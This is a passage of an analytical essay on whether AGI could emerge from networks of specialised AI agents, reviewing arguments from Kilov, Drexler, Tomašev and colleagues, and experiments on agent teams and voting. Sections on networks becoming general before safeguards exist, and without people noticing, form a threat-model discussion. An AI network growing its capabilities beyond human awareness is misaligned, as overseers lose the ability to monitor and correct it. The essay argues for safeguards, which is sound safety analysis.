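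In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that people mostly do more with more too. He describes an experiment in which participants read a story about a general who splits his army into small groups that converge on a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only 3 of 15 participants found it when nobody told them the story was relevant.

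Experts don't seem to do much better outside their own field. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists diagnosed heart cases poorly, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the rules. He argues that anyone who considers such people intelligent must, to be consistent, say the same of an "archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no common principles.

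Kilov's argument is a strong one against setting a standard that most people would fail. It is much weaker as an argument that the archipelago is general, because it compares the archipelago with the skills a person has rather than with the person's ability to learn new ones. A neurologist's skill may not extend to hearts, but the neurologist can retrain as a cardiologist. Nothing in the archipelago can learn a new specialty unless someone adds that ability. Kilov accepts that people can learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields, usually by acquiring knowledge of each field, which a fixed set of specialists can't do. His tumour example supports the same conclusion. In related experiments, a one-sentence instruction to use the story as a hint made most of the difference, with 76% of participants in one experiment and all of them in another reaching at least a partial solution.

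Several definitions of general intelligence centre on this ability to learn. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information, and says this excludes narrow specialists. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up skills it wasn't prepared for. Fletcher and Khan explain that he does this because a developer can achieve high performance on known tasks with enough data. By these standards, a collection of systems that were each trained for their own tasks can have a wide range of skills without being generally intelligent.

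Definitions based on learning also have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's definition risks being so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle, though it also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes that Chollet calls even human cognition general only "in a limited sense". It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead of arguing about generality. Adaptation speed is a sensible thing to measure in a combined system, but it wouldn't by itself show how many kinds of task the system can adapt to.

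On balance, the critics of the archipelago are right that it would not be AGI, but Kilov is right about the stakes. Learning an unfamiliar job is an intellectual task that people routinely do, so a fixed set of specialist systems falls short of AGI even if it covers every job that exists today. It could still replace a great many workers or do serious harm, since neither requires transferring insights from one field to another. Governments should therefore not wait for proof of such transfer before paying attention.

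The pure archipelago also differs from the networks people are building. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) suggests that a society of specialists could have many of the useful properties of AGI if it covered enough domains, settled conflicts between its members and passed structured information from one field to another. Transfer between fields would then happen through the connections between specialists, even if each one remained narrow. Most of today's agents also run on general-purpose models, so they can already apply some of what they know outside their assigned jobs.

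A network may even adapt in one way that a single model can't. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, criticizes large models for keeping the same structure when a much simpler kind of program would suit the problem better. A network can call the simpler program or add it as a new member. If a person has to notice the gap and build the missing specialist, people are still doing much of the learning, and withholding their work would hold the network back. If the agents find the gap, write or train the specialist and put it to work themselves, the network is learning new jobs in the sense Bakshi and Chollet mean, and the objection that it is only a collection of experts no longer applies.

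## The argument that AGI could come from combination, premise by premise

The idea of a network of AI systems that builds whatever specialist it lacks predates today's agents. It is central to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model Drexler (2019) described in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler thought it made more sense to look at the services AI research actually produces, which perform tasks such as translation, than to picture very advanced AI as a mind pursuing goals, as researchers usually had. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over, and developing new services then becomes one of the services. In the long run, the whole collection could match a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, even if no part of it was a mind with plans for the world.

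Drexler both described and recommended this future. In his account, people supply the goals, agents are one of many kinds of product, and a general-purpose agent that acts on its own offers nothing that the services can't. He accepted that the services could create their own risks, for example by helping someone build a dangerous agent.

### What the later versions claim

Tomašev and colleagues cite CAIS as a precedent but warn that a network might reach AGI without anyone having built in safeguards. They cautiously claim that AGI "may initially emerge" as a patchwork.

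*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* goes much further and calls the picture of a single giant mind "almost certainly wrong". It argues from history that the next step in intelligence will be a society of people and AI agents. Primates, it says, became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. The paper also holds that a single reasoning model already works like a small society, because its written reasoning contains voices that question and correct one another. This makes the thesis hard to test, because one model that became AGI on its own would confirm it as well as a network would.

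*Position* is about deliberately engineered systems, and its claim gets stronger as it goes on. Combining agents is a "foreseeable pathway" to AGI in the title, a necessary one in the abstract, and the "inevitable successor" to large single models by the end of the introduction.

The newest version of the argument is an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays from Google DeepMind. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that the intelligence of such a network will lie in the rules, precedents and feedback of the scaffold, rather than in any one agent. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* shares two authors with the essay, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent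 support for the idea.

Google DeepMind does not have a settled view either. Two months later, the same institute published *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by one of the company's research scientists. The essay lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which places that coordination after AGI has arrived.

None of these works sets out its case in numbered steps, but together they suggest an argument with five premises:

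1. Different AI systems are good at different things.
2. Coordination can pool their skills at a bearable cost.
3. For most work, cheap specialists beat one expensive model.
4. Shared protocols let systems connect without anyone planning the whole.
5. The whole could become general before any single model does, and people might not notice.

### Are the skills really spread out?

AI ability is uneven. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a model can reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Scaffolds tuned to one field add to the unevenness.

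*Position* offers a reason why the unevenness might last, which it calls the Average Trap. A model with a single adjustable number illustrates the problem. The model does best on one task when the number is 0 and on another when it is 2, and its error on each task is the square of the distance from that task's best setting. Training on both tasks equally puts the number at 1, which gives an error of 1 on each. Two specialist models, one set to 0 and the other to 2, would have no error on their own tasks. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, but the paper derives a similar penalty whenever different tasks have different best settings.

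The model in this example can't tell which task it is facing, but a large language model can, because it reads the request. It can therefore treat a poem and a tax return quite differently. With enough parameters, one setting of those parameters may be close to the best for both tasks, and the penalty would then nearly disappear. The paper assumes ample capacity a few pages later, when it compares how much data each approach needs.

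A broader objection to CAIS and its successors comes from foundation models, which took over the field just after Drexler wrote. A developer trains one of these broad models once, at great expense, and then adapts it cheaply to many tasks. The general-purpose models behind today's agents are examples. Suppose that training a separate model for each of fifty kinds of task costs $1 billion per model, or $50 billion in all. If a broad model costs $5 billion and each adaptation costs $10 million, the same fifty tasks cost $5.5 billion. Hardly anyone would choose the first method, so most specialists will be versions of a few broad models, and they'll probably inherit the same weaknesses.

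Pooling only helps when the members fail at different things. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes an essay by Alex Imas and Andrew Koh, economists at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. It reports a test of 100 people in six fields, in which performance in one field did little to predict performance in the others. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model lack this advantage because, according to Infobae, another copy often adds capacity for work without adding a different perspective.

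Two agents built on the same model still differ if one can read a hospital's records and the other can't. A defender of the premise can point to this difference, and it is a good reason to expect agents to work together. But the agents differ only in access, as with the tools in the financial report, while the argument for AGI depends on gaps in ability that other members can fill. Agents that share a base model will have fewer of those gaps than their job titles would lead us to expect.

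### What coordination costs

Even real specialists lose something when they work together. Suppose that three of them cover ten kinds of task, with the first handling four kinds and the others three each. All ten kinds are equally common, and no specialist ever fails at its own part. An orchestrator sends each task to the right specialist 90% of the time. Finishing the task then takes five handovers, in which one agent passes work or results to another, and each handover succeeds 95% of the time. If one mistake is enough to ruin the task, the chance of success is

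0.90 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70

So a team of flawless specialists fails on about three tasks in ten. Small changes to the set-up make a large difference:

| Set-up | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| As described | 70% |
| The orchestrator always picks the right specialist | 77% |
| Each handover succeeds 99% of the time | 86% |
| A checker catches four in five failed handovers, and the agents try those once more | 85% |
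| The task needs ten handovers instead of five | 54% |

The team can still do a wider range of tasks than its individual members, since the first specialist alone could do only 40% of the tasks. But a single general-purpose model that could do 75% of the tasks of every kind would beat the team and need no handovers. Whether combining systems is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the best single model is, which changes every few months.

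The calculation also assumes that handovers fail independently. If failures cluster, so that a task confuses either every agent or none, the team does better than 70%. In the extreme case the five handovers act like one, and the success rate rises to about 86%. But failures are likely to cluster when all the agents run on one model, and a checker built on that model may well miss the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

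*Position* accepts that adding agents often makes a system worse, because of poor design, agents that work at cross purposes and the difficulty of checking results. Adding agents also gives the orchestrator more ways to choose the wrong one. For an orchestrator that uses a neural network, the paper's upper limit on the error rate rises with the square root of the number of agents, so going from 4 agents to 100 multiplies the limit by five. The paper concludes that an intermediate number of agents is best. As written, though, its formula gives that result only if adding agents also makes each agent's job simpler, which the paper doesn't show.

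The paper responds to the record of failures by arguing that good design solves the problem. It recommends placing checks after long chains of work, where errors have piled up, and before decisions that later steps depend on. The example above shows why this is sensible advice. But the paper also says that most current frameworks are presented as agentic AI without truly being so. If every failure is a sign of bad design, it is hard to see what result could count against the claim that good design solves the problem.

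Coordination may need less design than expected. *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, retracts its author's earlier view that people would need to build teams of agents as carefully as a company, and that this would take time. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. This is an experienced user's impression rather than a measurement, and the essay by Imas, Koh and Legg takes nearly the opposite view. According to Infobae, the essay argues that coordination is what AI lacks today, and that almost no benchmark measures how well two agents pass work to each other.

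Both could be right about different agents. A developer that trains its agents together can teach them one another's habits, but there is no reason to expect this to help them work with another company's agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinator can deal with every agent directly, without the layers of management that a human organisation needs. They also expect copies of one model to work together smoothly, but that advantage conflicts with the premise about uneven skills, because agents that are more alike coordinate more easily but gain less from it.

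### The economic argument

Tomašev and colleagues base much of their case on price. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a custom specialist model might still cost slightly less. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers to choose between them.

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, 90 of them routine, and the best model costs $1 per task while a specialist costs 10 cents. Sending everything to the best model costs $100. Sending it only the ten hard tasks, and the rest to specialists, costs $19, so any sensible firm would use the mixture. But the strongest model still does the ten hard tasks, which are the ones that matter for AGI. Price determines which systems do most of the world's work, but not which system first becomes able to do nearly all of it, because developers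 build their largest models for the hard tasks and can do without the routine ones.

*Position* makes the more ambitious economic claim that specialists need far less data. A task's dimension is the number of independent ways its inputs can vary. In the paper's model, halving the error on a problem of dimension *D* takes 2*ᴰ* times as much data, or about a million times as much when the dimension is 20. If a router splits the problem into parts of dimension 5, each part needs only 32 times as much. The paper says this saving outweighs the overhead of routing.

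However, the comparison gives the team a large advantage by assuming that somebody has already divided the problem correctly, while the single model has to learn without knowing that any divisions exist. A single model that discovered the divisions during training would get much of the same saving. The paper partly acknowledges this when it cites mixture-of-experts models, which are single models, as evidence for its theory. The mathematics supports dividing up work, but the division can happen inside a single model as easily as between companies.

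An older objection is that economic incentives push tools towards generality and agency, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen have argued. A program that books flights is worth more than one that only lists them, and one that can also dispute a refund is worth more still. Each added ability saves the customer work and makes the product less specialised. If this continues, the market of specialised systems will give way to a few very general agents.

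Drexler disagreed, at least about the most important decisions. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, presumably because a firm can take an AI's advice and still make the decision itself. Events since then fit Bostrom and Branwen's view better. One Useful Thing reports that the most popular app in Apple's App Store was Muse, a personal agent from Meta that does errands without waiting for instructions, and that OpenAI, SpaceX and Google have similar products. People clearly want AI that acts. Chasing an airline credit is very different from running a company, so this doesn't refute Drexler, but it weakens the idea that AI would stay divided into narrow services because customers preferred it that way.

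The economic argument also doesn't fit the definition of patchwork AGI well. Tomašev and colleagues describe the result as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people's main remaining job is orchestration and verification. But even their weaker sense of patchwork AGI, which allows human members, requires the agents to do the coordinating. An economy that people orchestrate might therefore be very productive without being AGI.

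### Connections that nobody planned

Protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easy for one system to use another. According to Tomašev and colleagues, how soon general ability could emerge depends largely on how easy it is to connect agents. Businesses that adopt a new technology often become less productive at first, while they reorganise, and more productive later, as happened with electricity. If agents remain hard to install, the network will stay sparse and any general ability will come late. The network could instead become dense faster than anyone can build safeguards if standards make installation almost effortless.

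A sceptic would say that a protocol solves the easiest part of the problem. It sets the format of a request, but a bank must still decide whether to trust an unknown agent and settle who pays when the work is wrong. Businesses have good reasons to keep strangers' agents out, and at the end of 2025 few agent products supported A2A. On this view, every useful connection will involve a contract and a security review, so combining systems will take some planning.

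But agents can also connect without a shared protocol, by using ordinary language. One Useful Thing describes how Muse found an airline credit that was about to expire and, with its user's agreement, contacted the airline to ask for an extension. According to the post, such agents are likely to swamp customer service departments through telephone and chat lines that companies built for people. If an airline answers those lines with its own agent, two companies' systems are negotiating without either company having arranged it. Businesses would find this harder to block than A2A requests, because they need to talk to their customers.

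So agents could plausibly become linked without a plan, and to some extent they already are, but it is much less certain what those links would produce. Moltbook linked tens of thousands of agents that built very little on one another's posts, and a million agents negotiating refunds would be no closer to AGI. For links to produce new abilities, agents would have to rely on one another's results repeatedly, in chains long enough to do work that none could do alone. Handover errors multiply in such chains, and without a plan nobody is responsible for adding checks.

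### First, and without anyone noticing

The last premise contains two claims, and the first is that the whole could become general before any of its parts. The usual comparisons support this less than they seem to, because in every case the members were already general. Tomašev and colleagues mention research institutions, which solve problems that no single scientist could, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* relies on the history of human societies. But a chemist can already read, argue, plan a week's work and learn some biology if the project needs it. These examples show only that general minds achieve more together, so they don't establish that a group can be general when its members aren't.

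The better reply is that today's models are already broad, and if a model lacks only one or two of the abilities that general intelligence requires, another component might supply them. For example, an agent that keeps good records could partly make up for GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories. This kind of combination seems quite possible. It would also be less exotic than the word "patchwork" suggests, since one strong model would do most of the reasoning and the other parts would supply the few abilities it lacked.

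Single models are improving quickly, however, and may gain the missing abilities themselves. As evidence of how far individual agents were from AGI, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks of under three hours. That figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that point. The tasks are mostly software tasks and the model needs to succeed only half the time, so the result doesn't show that the model is general. But the gap that combinations were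 supposed to fill has narrowed a great deal in about a year.

A network can include the best available model and, if nothing else works, hand it the whole task. A well-run network should therefore never be worse than its best member, and better models make better networks. This is correct, but it makes the dispute one about timing. Suppose that the length of task a single model can manage doubles every four months, and that a good team of agents can manage tasks twice as long as its best member can. The team then reaches any given level four months before a single model does. If combining agents multiplied the length by eight, the lead would be a year. If it added only a tenth, the lead would be a couple of weeks, which is too short to do much with. Experiments that compare teams with their best member can measure this advantage, so they matter more to this premise than any analogy.

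Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* suggests that AGI "may already be here", given how much current models can do, and that people keep raising the standard for it. Calling current models AGI looks premature under the definition used here. If AGI does already exist, a combination of systems could not be the first AGI, only a stronger one. The article also argues that intelligence is fundamentally social and favours systems of many agents, which is compatible with its suggestion that AGI may already exist.

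The second claim is that people might not notice if AGI arose this way. People have tested single models extensively and still disagree about whether AGI is here, which weakens the contrast Tomašev and colleagues draw between a combined system and a single, testable model. Someone could also object that a system able to do nearly everything would be impossible to miss, since it would transform every business that used it.

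The essay by Imas, Koh and Legg gives a reason to doubt that objection. One of its four scenarios is a "minimal AGI", which matches or beats the average person at each task. According to Infobae, firms in this scenario keep their usual size and employment barely changes, because human teams with complementary strengths still perform better. Pay does fall for skills that the machine has matched. The essay comes from a company that sells AI, and Imas, Koh and Legg say the theoretical model it relies on is not a forecast. Still, it describes a coherent world in which AGI exists and the most visible statistics look normal. The signs would be even fainter in a network, since each company would see only its own agents getting a little more useful.

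### From "could happen" to "will happen first"

The premises support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that AGI could come from a combination of systems, none of which is AGI alone. The stronger is that AGI will come from such a combination before it comes as a single model.

The weak conclusion requires only that systems have some real differences in ability and that coordination is good enough to pool their abilities. It doesn't depend on price or open protocols, because one wealthy developer could build the combination at a loss and write its own protocols. Those two premises matter for the separate question of whether AGI could arise across many companies without anyone intending it. That is less likely than deliberate assembly, since it needs long chains of reliable work between agents that nobody trained to cooperate, but none of the objections rules it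 out.

The strong conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. They aren't independent, however. Easier coordination makes specialists more attractive, which raises the figure, while the trade-off between similar and complementary agents lowers it. The calculation shows only that a conclusion can be improbable even when each premise is plausible. The premise that combined systems would reach AGI first is the weakest of the five, because it depends on a lead that no one has measured for general ability and that fast progress in single models would shorten.

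Researchers at Google DeepMind don't claim the strong conclusion either. A Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), says they acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a collective system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI could equally arise as one model. They argue that it makes sense to act now because networks of agents are getting more complicated anyway and rules for them will be harder to introduce later.

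This is a reasonable position, and it needs only the weak conclusion, because recommending safeguards for combined systems doesn't require believing that they will reach AGI first. The opposite mistake is to treat the argument as a reason to stop worrying about single models. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* comes close to this when it warns against policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist", by which it means a single superintelligent mind. Even if combined systems reached AGI first, that warning would be sound only if single models stopped improving before they got there too, and none of the five premises gives any reason to expect that. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for networks as well as for each agent, which is the better policy for anyone who doesn't know whether combined systems or single models will reach AGI first.

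## What experiments show about combining AI systems

Experiments can measure how much a team of agents outperforms its best member. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison of single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The single agents and the teams could produce the same amount of text, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average (a token is a word or part of a word). They also had the same instructions and tools, so no agent could fail merely because it lacked a code interpreter, which was the weakness of the financial report example.

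### One agent against a team

The teams differed in how their members communicated:

- In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks what they send back.
- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate one another's answers for three rounds and try to agree.
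- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents send one another a limited number of messages.

Kim and colleagues tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. In the main experiment, every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the results are only indirect evidence about combining systems with different abilities.

The table gives a single agent's average success rate and how much that rate changed when a team did the work.

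| Task set | What the agents do | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many web pages | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Run a computer by typing commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft | Make items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
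| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means that success on Finance Agent rose from 35% to 63%. Debating teams did best on web search (+9%) and office work (+6%). The average change across all teams and task sets was −0.3%, but results varied so much that this average is of little use for choosing a design.

The most important factor was whether the task could be split. Financial analysis can be, much as in the financial report example, but making a wall in Minecraft cannot. A single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages about the other two used up text that the team needed for thinking.

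The finance result is the best evidence here that dividing labour can help even when every agent has all the tools, but two details weaken it. The independent team gained 57% although its members never exchanged a message, so much of the benefit may come from including three attempts in the final answer rather than from coordination. The teams could also take more steps. A single agent could take at most 10, while the three agents in a centralised team could take 3 steps each per round for up to 5 rounds, or 45 in total. A team could therefore run more searches even with the same amount of text, and a single agent with 45 short steps might have closed part of the gap.

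The software and terminal results are also rough, because each comes from only 20 tasks per model and design. Kim and colleagues estimate that a single result of this kind could be off by about 20 percentage points either way. The pattern across many models is more reliable than any one result.

### Better agents gain less from a team

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Some such limit makes sense, because a team can add successes only on tasks the single agent would fail. Those make up 65% of the tasks when the agent succeeds 35% of the time but only 10% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and the team still has to use part of its budget for messages.

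They describe the shrinking benefit of extra agents as their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. Their analysis estimates many effects at once and gives each a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least that strong if there were no real effect. Because results from the same task set tend to resemble one another, they also ran a stricter analysis that allows for this. The p-value for the shrinking benefit rises from 0.004 in the ordinary analysis to 0.105 in the stricter one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. As confirmation, they cite a p-value of 0.004 from the stricter analysis, but it belongs to a different effect, that teams also tend to do well on tasks a single agent does well.

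The 45% figure is also less exact than it looks, because it comes from dividing one estimate by another and the first could easily be zero. The table also contains exceptions to it. Debating teams improved on a single agent that already managed 63% of the office work, while centralised teams did worse at the terminal tasks even though a single agent managed only 34%.

Still, other results point the same way. On the software and terminal tasks, the 45% rule held for about 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web search:

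| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41% |

The weaker the single agent, the more the team improved on it, and with teams all three models performed at about the same level. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user could expect. But the pattern in the table is what we would expect if teams mostly fix failures that a better model wouldn't have made.

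Predicting which team will work is harder. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picked the best design for 87% of the configurations they had set aside for testing. For the three newer models, it always picked the hybrid team, which was never the best design. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% of the variation in success. Adding measurements of how the agents coordinated raised this to only 36.3%, and the full formula explained 37.3%. The experiment gives a decent picture of which kinds of task suit a team, but it doesn't provide a general rule for predicting which team will work.

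The shrinking benefit weakens the claim that combined systems will reach AGI first, but doesn't refute it. That claim depends on tasks no single model can do yet, where a single agent's success rate is low by definition, which leaves room for a team to do better. The terminal tasks show that a low success rate isn't enough for a team to help, because the work must also divide into parts that the agents can do separately.

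### How errors spread and how voting catches them

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. A single agent failed at 53% of the tasks on average and an independent team at 63%, or about 1.2 times as often, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as one agent.

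The larger numbers are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. They don't predict performance once the analysis accounts for the other measurements. The order of the teams is more informative than the sizes of the numbers. Teams with some form of checking contain mistakes better than teams without it. The three designs with checking reduced factual errors by 23% on average, whereas independent teams made slightly more of them than a single agent.

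Checking has its own risks. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what made up 1.8% of the errors counted for centralised teams but 12.4% for hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. Hybrid teams also took an average of 44 turns to do what a single agent did in 7.

Simple arithmetic shows why checking matters so much for long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a job takes 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. The chance of finishing without an error is

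0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a very accurate agent fails at almost two jobs in three. Now let three agents do every step and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, a step goes wrong only when two or more agents err at the same time, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

At three errors per million steps, the team finishes the 1,000-step job 99.7% of the time. The team is now reliable enough to be useful, even though no individual agent has improved.

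The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose that in one error out of ten, all three agents make the same mistake, perhaps because the same wording confuses them. They then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. This happens once in every 10,000 steps, so the chance of finishing falls to about 90%, and the team fails roughly 30 times as often as it did when the errors were independent. Adding more agents that make the same mistake doesn't help. The number of agents therefore matters less than whether they fail for different reasons, and copies of one model are likely to fail for the same reasons.

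### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), a research group at the company Cognizant, have shown how much voting can achieve under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. According to earlier research cited in the paper, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

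MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and must reply with the next move and the resulting positions. MAKER then passes those positions to the next agent. All the agents are copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't do extended reasoning before it answers.

Several copies attempt each move, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If the first three copies give the same answer, the vote ends there; otherwise, the system runs more copies. This uses little computation on easy moves and more on the few difficult ones.

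Meyerson and colleagues derive the chance of completing the whole puzzle. Let *p* be the chance that one copy gets a move right, *k* the lead that an answer needs, and *s* the number of moves. If wrong votes all go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, and errors are independent, the chance of success is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For the twenty-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Lead needed to win the vote | Each copy is right 99% of the time | Each copy is right 99.9% of the time |
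|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | almost 100% |

Raising the required lead by two votes can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The lead needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move.

The method depends on splitting the job into very small steps. An agent that had to make 10,000 moves in a row, at 99.9% accuracy per move, would get the entire sequence right about once in 22,000 attempts, so correct answers would almost never appear often enough to win a vote. When each agent makes only one move, nearly every vote is correct.

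In the actual run, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, but the errors in individual votes were not fully independent. In an early check that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, independent errors should have made the first two votes both wrong on only one or two moves, but this happened much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER avoids most of the problem by discarding any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write long replies. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

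Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a team of agents solved a problem that a single agent cannot. This is true under the experiment's rules, which didn't allow agents to use tools. With a code interpreter, a single agent could write a short program that solves the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they used the puzzle as a convenient way to test whether models can follow a long procedure. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but MAKER would probably fail the fair comparison described earlier, in which the single agent gets every tool that could help.

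The researchers also supplied the strategy, so MAKER was tested only on what they call execution, which is carrying out a solution, and not on insight, which is working out how to solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents break problems down themselves and reported promising results on multiplying large numbers. Discovering how to split up a scientific question or a legal dispute is much harder, and some problems may not split into small steps at all.

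The experiment by Meyerson and colleagues supports the claim that voting can make a mediocre model extremely reliable when a job consists of small steps, somebody knows the procedure, and most copies get each step right. A lot of office work may be like this. But the million agents together could do only one kind of task, and each of them could already do any single step of it. This is much narrower than their suggestion that today's models already have nearly all the raw intelligence that a superintelligent combination would need.

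### When adding agents stops helping

A team of three may be too small to show what larger teams can do. Kim and colleagues also tested two Google models in teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven when its copies debated, and gained little from having more than five when an orchestrator directed them.

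Conversation was the main overhead. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. If the team still had only 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 31, or roughly one sentence. Agents can be expected to do poor work with so few tokens per turn.

The experiment fairly tests how best to spend a fixed budget, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer adds agents and pays for all the text they need, as a company attempting something very hard would do. It therefore can't rule out that a large, well-funded team of agents could do things that a team of nine on a tight budget can't.

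Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, let the budget grow. The title refers to an observation from software engineering that adding people to a project can slow it down. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. All the agents ran on one model from the Chinese company Moonshot. As teams grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell and then rose, with the lowest point at about eight agents on most tasks.

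Eight isn't necessarily the best size for a team, though. Larger teams used more tokens in total, and the measure doesn't account for how good the resulting application was. The study does show that coordination starts to take more tokens per agent at a fairly small team size, at least when nobody has organised the communication carefully. Wu and colleagues then designed a more structured team with a central coordinator and fewer messages between specialists. It built applications about as good as those from existing frameworks with a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

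In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam applies the same idea to very large numbers of agents. He is responding to models in which millions of parallel agents speed up AI research so much that AI quickly becomes far more capable. He thinks more agents mainly add speed, because they can work on many problems at once, and do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the benefit on harder problems falls off quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

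A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model attempts 100 problems. It always solves 30 of them, solves each of another 20 one time in ten, and can't solve the other 50. One copy solves 32 on average. Ten independent copies solve about 43 between them, and a hundred solve practically all of the 50 that the model is able to solve. A million copies would finish sooner but still solve only 50, because the remaining problems require an idea that none of the copies produces.

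Even the rise from 32 to 50 depends on recognising a correct answer when one copy finds it. That is easy if a computer can check the answer, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. Producing a hundred business plans is little help if nobody can tell which one is good.

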